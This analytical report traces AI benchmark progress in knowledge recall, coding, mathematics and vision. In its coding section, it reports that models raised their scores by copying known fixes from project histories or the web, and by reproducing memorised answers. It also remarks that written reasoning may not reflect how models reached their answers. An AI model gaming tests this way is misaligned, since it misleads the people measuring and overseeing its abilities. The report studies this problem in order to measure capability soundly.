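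The best record of the period since then is *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models no tools and told them to answer only if they were confident. In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with size.

By the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in its maximum setting had the best accuracy, at 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company had by then removed questions that models found too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 29-point rise from the earlier figure probably understates the improvement. There is little sign that models had memorised the 600 questions Artificial Analysis had made public. Across 86 models, the average net score on public questions was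 within 0.2 points of the score on private ones.

So factual recall has not been slow to improve recently, at least for the best models. Larger models are an obvious explanation, but leading developers rarely publish their models' sizes. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has more than twice the effective capacity of GPT-5, with a wide margin of error. But he infers capacity from the number of facts a model recalls, which better data could also increase, so his estimate isn't independent evidence that size caused the improvement.

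### Tests that mix recall with reasoning

Even a model that knows the relevant chemistry may have to work through several steps to answer a question on GPQA Diamond, which is often grouped with knowledge tests. Reasoning training can therefore raise a model's score without teaching it new facts. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, with the same number of parameters, and released it less than a month after V3. In Epoch AI's tests, V3 scored 57% on GPQA Diamond and R1 scored 72%.

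The longer record is less clear about when progress sped up. The frontier score in Epoch AI's data was already rising before reasoning models appeared:

| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 76–77% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% |

Adjusted for guessing, scores rose by about 2.0 in log-odds from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by the same amount from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok 4. Each gain took about a year. The first estimate is imprecise because GPT-4 scored only six points above the guessing level on a test of 198 questions. The comparison between V3 and R1 is better evidence that reasoning training helped.

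In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a further rise of 1.3 in log-odds over 14 months. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 1.2 in log-odds in about a year. The benchmarks may have different slopes, and GPQA Diamond was close to its ceiling, but these figures give no reason to think that recall was falling behind over that period.

The mix of the two skills is more obvious in Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI says that nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, on more than 100 subjects. Some questions require a long mathematical argument, and others require specialist knowledge of a narrow field. Early scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for the reasoning model o1, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with tools, but a single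 score doesn't separate the gains from better reasoning, more stored knowledge and the tools.

Artificial Analysis now uses a revised version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In principle, a model could gain up to 50 points on it without learning any new facts. Multiple-choice biology tests have the same problem when people treat them as measures of knowledge.

### Reasoning as a way to retrieve facts

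Reasoning can still help a model find a fact it has stored, just as a person may remember an actor's name by going through the actor's films. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models with their reasoning switched on and off, counting a question as answered if at least one of several attempts was right. Reasoning raised the share of questions answered for every model on every set of questions, and weaker models benefited more.

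Li's results suggest that the benefit of reasoning is usually small when only one answer counts. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, though the effects ranged from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. Reasoning helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure ones, as we would expect if it retrieves knowledge but does not create it.

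Reinforcement learning could raise a model's recall score at a fixed size by making it better at retrieving facts it has already stored. This is an exception to the idea that practice cannot improve recall. However, the gains would stop once the model could retrieve everything it had stored, and Li found no sign that such gains had added up to a trend over time.

### Declining to answer

AA-Omniscience also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining to answer does not lower the score. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially.

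A model can improve its net score by learning when to decline. In Jackson and colleagues' results, GPT-5 got 39% of questions right, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong and its net score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right but had a better net score of −6, because its hallucination rate was 26% and it got only about 22% wrong.

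Declining to answer more often also accounts for part of the recent progress. The best net score rose from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus in November 2025 to 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a year later. Gemini's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If it had answered as readily as Claude 4.1 Opus when it did not know, it would have got about 20% wrong and scored 38. Roughly 16 points of the 49-point rise came from declining more often, but this estimate is approximate because the questions changed.

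The hallucination rate alone is almost no guide to how much a model knows, because a model that declines every question would have a rate of zero. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

Accuracy counts a refusal as a failure, so a cautious model can also seem to know less than it does. Claude Opus's accuracy on Li's questions fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 67.6% in version 4.7 and 61.9% in version 4.8. The later versions declined to answer more often, which Li thinks explains most of the fall.

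### What search changes

With a search tool, a model can look up a fact instead of recalling it. Suppose one model has stored 40% of the answers to a test and another has stored 70%, and each can find 90% of its missing answers online. Their scores are 30 points apart without search but 94% and 97% with it, so most of the difference in stored knowledge no longer shows in the results.

Scores with and without search therefore measure different skills and do not belong on the same trend line. For this reason, Li left results obtained with search out of his comparison. Google's FACTS Leaderboard scores a model's stored knowledge separately from its other factual skills, as Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* explains. In OpenAI's September 2026 results for Humanity's Last Exam, all the models had access to tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude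 Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, a gap that could come from differences in searching, knowledge or reasoning.

Search helps more with some questions than with others. On GPQA, skilled people from outside the field got 34% right even with access to the web, compared with 65% for experts. They could look up facts but often lacked the background to use them.

A model also needs some stored knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

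## Coding and mathematics

Coding and mathematics have the longest public records of fast progress. Answers in both can largely be checked, but only coding earns AI developers much money. If mathematics has progressed as fast as coding, commercial demand is unlikely to explain both records.

### From single functions to whole repositories

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each of its 164 problems gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model writes the rest, and a program tests the finished function. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. In June 2024, Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

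In SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced isolated functions with real bug reports from 12 public Python projects, which averaged 438,000 lines of code. The model had to find each fault as well as fix it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests used for grading, both hidden from the model. One set fails on the original code and should pass after the fix, while the other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards. In October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the bugs. It was given a selection of files and could not run any code. Later harnesses let models search a project, edit files and run code.

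OpenAI then paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set and 16% on the original one with the same harness, so the choice of problems alone doubled its score. The rise from 1.96% to 33.2% reflects better models, better harnesses and a different selection of problems. The set was also narrow. Epoch AI found that five projects supplied more than 80% of the problems and that most of the problems were small, clearly described bugs.

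SWE-bench Pro (2025) requires larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. The human fixes changed about 17 lines in the sample of SWE-bench Verified problems that METR studied. The frontier score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Terminal-Bench gives a model a command line and a working computer system instead of a single project. It launched in 2025 with 80 tasks, which included configuring networks and analysing data. Version 3.0 added tasks involving databases, chip designs, formal proofs and music scores, and allowed internet access. Version 4.0 gives the model eight hours for each task. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 57.9% on version 4.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

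| Benchmark | Code the model has to deal with | Context and tools |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | One short function | A description, no tools |
| SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified | Large Python projects, usually with small fixes | A bug report; at first selected files, later tools for searching, editing and running code |
| SWE-bench Pro | Large projects, with longer changes across several files | Detailed instructions and similar tools |
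| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Whole systems, including databases and machine-learning models | A command line, the internet and eight hours |

Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench do not belong on one trend line. Terminal-Bench reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0, which introduced harder tasks. OpenAI lists the same model at 44.5% on version 4.0, for which Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and relaxed the time limits. Repairs can raise scores substantially. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 12.1%.

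Progress also varies within coding when benchmark versions stay the same. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose by 0.84 in log-odds on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but by only 0.07 on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, where both models scored between 72% and 75%. The newest results come from developers themselves. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 in November, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 62.3%.

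### Faulty tests and leaked answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The frontier score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of only 0.35 in log-odds. To investigate, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

Some tests required details that a model could not have inferred from the problem description. One bug report called for a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function named `get_annotation`. The report never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work outside the described problem. For example, one problem described a single missing root in an equation solver, but its tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

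There are about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so a frontier score of 80.9% left little room for further gains. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that coding ability had stalled.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of certain problems or their human-written fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them included a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

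It withdrew that recommendation after auditing Pro as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

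Some of these flaws can raise scores. OpenAI's engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that covered too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The agents put that share at 4.1%. The remaining flaws, which affect 23% to 25% of tasks, mostly cause correct work to fail. A model that failed all of those tasks and passed everything else would score 75% to 77%. The frontier score was 80.3%, so the best model must have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered unfair.

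Models can raise their scores on coding benchmarks by looking up the answers. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts, according to a software company's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

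Copying explains only part of the rise on Pro. Going from 23.3% to 80.3% is a gain of 2.60 in log-odds, and the gain is still 2.19 with the restricted score of 73.0%. If the earliest score also included copied fixes, the true gain was larger than 2.19. Blocking the web does not remove answers that a model memorised in training, but OpenAI found memorisation to be much rarer on Pro than on Verified.

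### Would maintainers accept the code?

Tests check what a program does, but maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a shared project, also want code that others can read and extend. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They did not know which changes came from AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for disagreement among reviewers.

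After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some had poor style, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported bug. METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a rejected change.

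The gap looks larger in time horizons. Each pair below uses the same model and the same problems.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about a sixth as long when based on maintainers' judgments as when based on the tests, a difference of 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, passing the tests came about 11 months before writing code that maintainers would accept. These figures are rough because few SWE-bench problems take people very long, so METR had to extrapolate.

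It is much less certain whether acceptable code is also improving more slowly. GPT-5's horizon was almost ten times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier, when measured by the tests, but the two were equal when measured by the maintainers' decisions. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, questions how much improvement the approval rates show. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did four times as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the maintainers' measure, and five models are too few to establish a trend. METR estimated that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best when released, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

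METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found an even larger gap on harder work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the changes and considered none ready to use. The ones that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, about a third of the time the original developers spent on an average task. The most common faults were inadequate tests and missing documentation. METR thought that softer skills such as testing and documenting code might be improving as fast as the ability to pass tests while remaining behind it.

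In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In an update a year later, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before, but called its new data unreliable, mainly because many developers now refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade quality directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 public projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers decided which requirements a change had to meet to be acceptable. Programs check some of these, such as the requirement that the model's own tests fail on the original code. A language model judges others, such as readability. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

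One task asks for a new logging function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed ordinary tests. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would move, and the maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the code.

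In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By September, OpenAI listed scores of 53% to 54% on the hardest 100 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Code quality therefore seems to be improving too, although the benchmark had moved to version 1.1 by then and OpenAI had instructed Astra to avoid unnecessary complexity and write clean, mergeable code. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

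Private code may be even harder for models. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on ten tasks from companies' unpublished software, such as calculating taxes or correcting bills. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. A ten-task test from one small company is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with other evidence that scores on public code overstate how useful models are at work.

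### From school arithmetic to FrontierMath

The early mathematics benchmarks followed a similar path, from easy problems with short solutions to problems that take specialists days. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 school word problems. Each solution takes two to eight arithmetic steps and ends in a single number. The best models scored about 55% at first, and OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Models still get a few of the problems wrong. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions one that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got wrong in May 2026, though it is something of a trick question that people also get wrong.

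Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 contest problems in a benchmark called MATH, and no model they tested got more than 6.9% right. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva reached 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when its most common answer over many attempts was counted. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by further pretraining an existing language model on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. They did not use reinforcement learning, so this early advance came from data and model size rather than practice with checked answers.

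The next big advance came with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 AIME and that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74%. OpenAI announced the two models four months apart, and the gain between them is 3.0 in log-odds. OpenAI credited both reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning that o1 wrote before answering, so their effects are hard to separate.

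With contest problems nearly exhausted, Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath from professional mathematicians. A program can still check the answers, which are numbers or other mathematical objects, but a specialist may need hours or days to reach them. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, on 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

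The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. In the extreme case that 42% of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong and no correct solution to those problems could earn credit, a score of 5% would be about 9% of the sound problems. Faulty answers could therefore have lowered early scores a little, but they cannot explain a rise to 97.6%. Models also improved quickly on the corrected set, where OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%.

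### Answers and proofs

All these benchmarks grade only the final answer, but mathematicians mainly want proofs. A model can reach a correct answer by guessing from a pattern or relying on an unproven assumption, but a proof is invalid if any step is wrong. To grade proofs automatically, a developer needs either proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, where a program can check every step, or a model that can reliably find errors in ordinary mathematical writing.

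In spring 2025, leading models were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested them on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with human experts grading the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points, and every other model got less than 5%. One of those was o3-mini, which OpenAI had reported as scoring 87% on the 2024 AIME at its highest setting. Olympiad problems are harder than most AIME problems, which accounts for some of the difference, but the graders also found that models left basic gaps in logic and confidently claimed to have proved things they had not.

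The gap closed quickly. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's judges graded Google's proofs by the same standards as the students' proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. Epoch AI considers this an early example of a good way to test work that is hard to grade, which is to use an existing system for judging people. Neither system was available to the public at the time, so publicly available models took longer to improve this much than the four months between the two contests.

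*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one way to make proofs checkable. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs, then rewarded another for writing proofs that earned high grades. The second model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Proofs improved once there was a usable way to grade them, which supports the view that progress depends on having a check. The result equally supports the view that developers can create checks where they choose to spend the effort.

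AI has since contributed to open questions. Mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and they have been trying to lower that distance. The proven bound stood at 246 for more than a decade before Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Such results are impressive, but a developer selected and announced the problems, so the results don't show how often a model fails at comparable ones.

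### Checkable answers or demand?

The table compares the pace of the two domains on benchmarks that cover at least eight months.

| Benchmark | Period | Frontier score | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 to June 2024 | 28.8% → 92% | 0.10 |
| MATH | March 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% → 33.6% | 0.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 to August 2025 | 33.2% → 74.9% | 0.15 |
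| SWE-bench Pro | Eight months from September 2025 | 23.3% → 80.3% | 0.32 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% → 97.6% | 0.47 |

Benchmarks have different slopes, so these figures can't establish that progress has been faster in mathematics than in coding. The last figure is also sensitive to single problems, and would be 0.40 a month if GPT-6 Astra had missed three Tier 4 problems instead of one. But nothing in the record suggests that progress in mathematics has been slower, and METR's 2025 comparison also put contest mathematics among the fastest domains.

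This is hard to reconcile with the idea that revenue sets the pace. Work on coding may have contributed to the gains in mathematics, since Cheng and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. But in the experiments on transfer in the opposite direction, mathematics training raised coding scores only about a quarter to a third as much as mathematics scores. If transfer from coding to mathematics is similar, mathematics scores would have fallen well behind coding scores without work on mathematics itself.

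Checkability explains the similar speeds more easily, and it also explains the order in which models learned skills within each domain. They learned to get final answers right before they learned to write proofs, and to pass tests before they learned to write code that maintainers would accept.

The comparison doesn't rule out developers' attention as a cause. Mathematics has more prestige than its revenue suggests. Developers entered the Olympiad and published the results, and in Deveci and Ataman's list, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported eight mathematics benchmarks and seven coding ones. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the original FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI, which disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of them. That access cannot fully explain high scores, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on Tier 4, but the commission does show how much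 OpenAI cared about mathematics. Developers may also train models on mathematics because they expect better reasoning elsewhere, which would give mathematics a commercial value that contest results do not reveal.

Coding's lead over less checkable work is smaller than test scores suggest. Discounting only the software result sixfold for unacceptable code would shrink METR's 40-to-100-fold gap between software and computer use to between 6 and 16 times, which is still large. The discount probably should not apply to software alone, because scripts also grade the computer-use benchmarks and may pass work that a person would reject. The merge studies therefore give strong reason to doubt the level of coding scores but only weak reason to doubt that coding has improved quickly.

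Mathematics is less exposed to this problem because a valid proof establishes its theorem even if it is inelegant, whereas a checking program may accept code that nobody wants to maintain. The best evidence for rapid progress therefore comes from mathematics, which has a weaker commercial case than coding. This suggests that checkable answers explain rapid progress better than revenue does.

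## Visual perception

Checkable answers are not enough for fast progress. Programs can draw endless practice pictures with known answers, yet visual perception improved more slowly than mathematics, at least until 2026. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. That year, the best of 11 models scored 13.3% on a test of reading analogue clocks, compared with 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

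A lack of initial success can't explain the delay either. If a model has a 13.3% chance of reading each clock correctly, 68% of groups of eight attempts at a clock will include both successes and failures, which is plenty for reinforcement learning.

### Picture questions that experts find hard

Models have almost caught up with human experts on vision benchmarks that attach a picture to an academic question. One of these, MMMU, has 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with diagrams, charts and tables. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists a score of 88.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 80.4%.

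Scores on chart reading are also high. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* model card lists GPT-5.2 as the top scorer, at 82.1%, on CharXiv's reasoning questions about charts from scientific papers. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88.9% in Moonshot's tests of its new Kimi K3 and rival models (Kimi, 2026). In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Specialist charts are harder. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 71% on a test of graphics such as survival curves and contour maps, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page.

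A model can do well on academic questions about images without seeing very well. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models scored 42.9% on MMMU without the images. For example, if a question describes an elderly smoker with a cough and asks which of four diseases the X-ray shows, a model that knows some medicine can rule out two of them without using the X-ray. Better knowledge and reasoning can therefore raise MMMU scores even if visual perception doesn't improve.

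### Tests of seeing itself

Other benchmarks use pictures that can be understood with little or no specialist knowledge. ClockBench has 180 clocks with 36 different faces, and four questions about each clock. The model has to read the time, add or subtract an interval, say what happens when a hand turns by a given angle, and convert the time to other time zones.

BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle, finding the piece that completes a shape and counting the blocks in a stack. Chen and colleagues excluded pictures with a lot of text and pictures that required cultural knowledge. They also gave 20 of the questions to children at one school. Most leading models did worse than the three-year-olds, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

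ZeroBench has 100 handmade questions on many kinds of visual reasoning. According to Codesota's *ZeroBench* page, all 20 models in the first evaluation scored zero.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Newest best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | 13.3% (2025) | 50.1% (2026 AI Index) | 90.1% |
| ZeroBench | 0% (2025) | 23% without tools, 46% with Python (July 2026) | – |
| BabyVision | 49.7% (January 2026) | 90.5% with Python (July 2026) | 94.1% |

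The July figures come from Kimi's results, where Claude Fable 5 had the top score on BabyVision and on ZeroBench with Python. On ZeroBench, a question counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, so the score for a single attempt would be lower.

On BabyVision, the gap between people and the best model shrank from 44 points to less than 4 in about six months. The best score rose by 2.27 in log-odds, or 0.38 a month, which is between the latest rates for SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath Tier 4. But the comparison favors the newer models because they could run Python code, while the January models had to answer from the picture alone. Kimi lists no BabyVision scores without Python. Chen and colleagues also published the questions, so later models may have trained on them or on close imitations.

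Some simple visual tasks were far from solved. The clock gap was still 40 points in the 2026 AI Index, and more than half of ZeroBench remained unsolved in July. But the general claim that AI can't see what a small child sees is out of date for models with tools.

### How a picture becomes tokens

The details of image processing vary from model to model, but a typical system works like this:

1. Software resizes the picture to dimensions that the model accepts. A thin line in a large photograph may end up less than one pixel wide.
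2. It cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 patches.
3. A vision encoder, a separate neural network, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it.
4. Many systems then merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Merging them in fours leaves 1,024 image tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.
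5. The language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question and writes an answer.

Precise information about position can be lost at several of these steps. If a clock's minute hand is 150 pixels long, its tip moves about 16 pixels per minute, or half the width of a token. If the clock is a quarter of that size, the tip moves 4 pixels per minute, so the model has to locate it to within about an eighth of a token's width to read the minute.

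A token's list of numbers is long enough to record such a position, but training may do little to teach the encoder to record it. Encoders often learn by matching pictures to captions, and a caption is more likely to mention a clock on a station wall than the angle of its minute hand. The encoder is also small compared with the rest of the model, with 400 million parameters in Kimi K2.5.

Longer reasoning can't restore a detail that the encoder has discarded. If two pictures produce identical image tokens, the model is equally likely to give any particular answer to either one, however long it reasons. If a mark is equally likely to be in any of four places and the tokens are the same for all four, the model's average accuracy can't exceed 25%. In practice, two slightly different pictures rarely produce identical tokens. The difference may just be too faint for the language model to use,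 and training could teach the model to pick it up.

Detail can also get lost later, when the model describes the image in words. *Vision language models are blind* (2024), which tested models on simple drawn shapes, is subtitled "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words".

 

Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for many of the errors on BabyVision. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described a line as curving down, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin, but it had switched to another line at a crossing. A phrase such as "continues down" may fit both lines at a crossing, whereas people follow the right line by eye. The model solved 13.2% of puzzles of this type, and people solved 89.5%.

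This explanation rests mainly on the reasoning that models wrote out, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. If words were the main obstacle, models should do better when they can draw the solution. Chen and colleagues tested this with three image generators on 280 adapted questions. The best, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of them solved any of the mazes or line-connecting puzzles. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because image generators may have other weaknesses.

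### Failing to see or failing to reason

Clock-reading tests can separate errors of sight from errors of reasoning, because an experimenter can change how a clock looks without changing what the model has to work out. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post by synthsentience, reports tests of this kind. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip was at the labels, but accuracy fell sharply when the tip stopped short, because the models often failed to extend the pointer's direction outwards. This makes the short hour hand harder to read than the minute hand.

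The models also confused the two hands when their lengths were similar. This error disappeared when the hour hand was red, the minute hand was blue, and the models were told which was which. The error evidently came from difficulty telling the hands apart, not from confusion about what each hand indicates. The post also describes a separate, non-visual error in converting a hand's position into an hour.

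Reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, whose scores predate the AI Index figure. They should have had an advantage if the main problem were working out the answer. The standard version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B scored 39.4% and its reasoning version 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. On BabyVision, reasoning raised Qwen's score slightly, from 19.5% to 22.2%.

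If the encoder had discarded the position of the hands, the two versions of Qwen should have done equally badly on clocks. They probably have very similar encoders, since they belong to the same model family, so most of the 25-point difference must arise after the picture has become tokens. The versions differ in both training and how long they reason, so it isn't clear which caused the reasoning version's lower score. Either way, that score is weak evidence of the limits of its encoder.

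### Was vision blocked or neglected?

Karpathy's point that developers skip checkable tasks worth little money may apply to vision. Few customers pay for clock reading, but many need help with charts and documents, and models score much higher on those. A shortage of training material does not explain the low scores. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* describes a program that draws gauges and varies their pointers, scales, fonts, lighting and clutter, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples in the style of BabyVision.

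The best recent evidence of neglect comes from models that can use tools on a picture. With Python, a model can crop and enlarge part of a picture, measure distances or follow a line pixel by pixel. The encoder then processes the enlarged part again, using more tokens for the same area. In the example above, an area of 128 by 128 pixels gets 16 image tokens at first and 1,024 when enlarged to fill the whole picture.

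Tools made little difference to ZeroBench scores in the results NVIDIA lists for Kimi K2.5 and its rivals, but they made a large difference in Kimi's July results.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |

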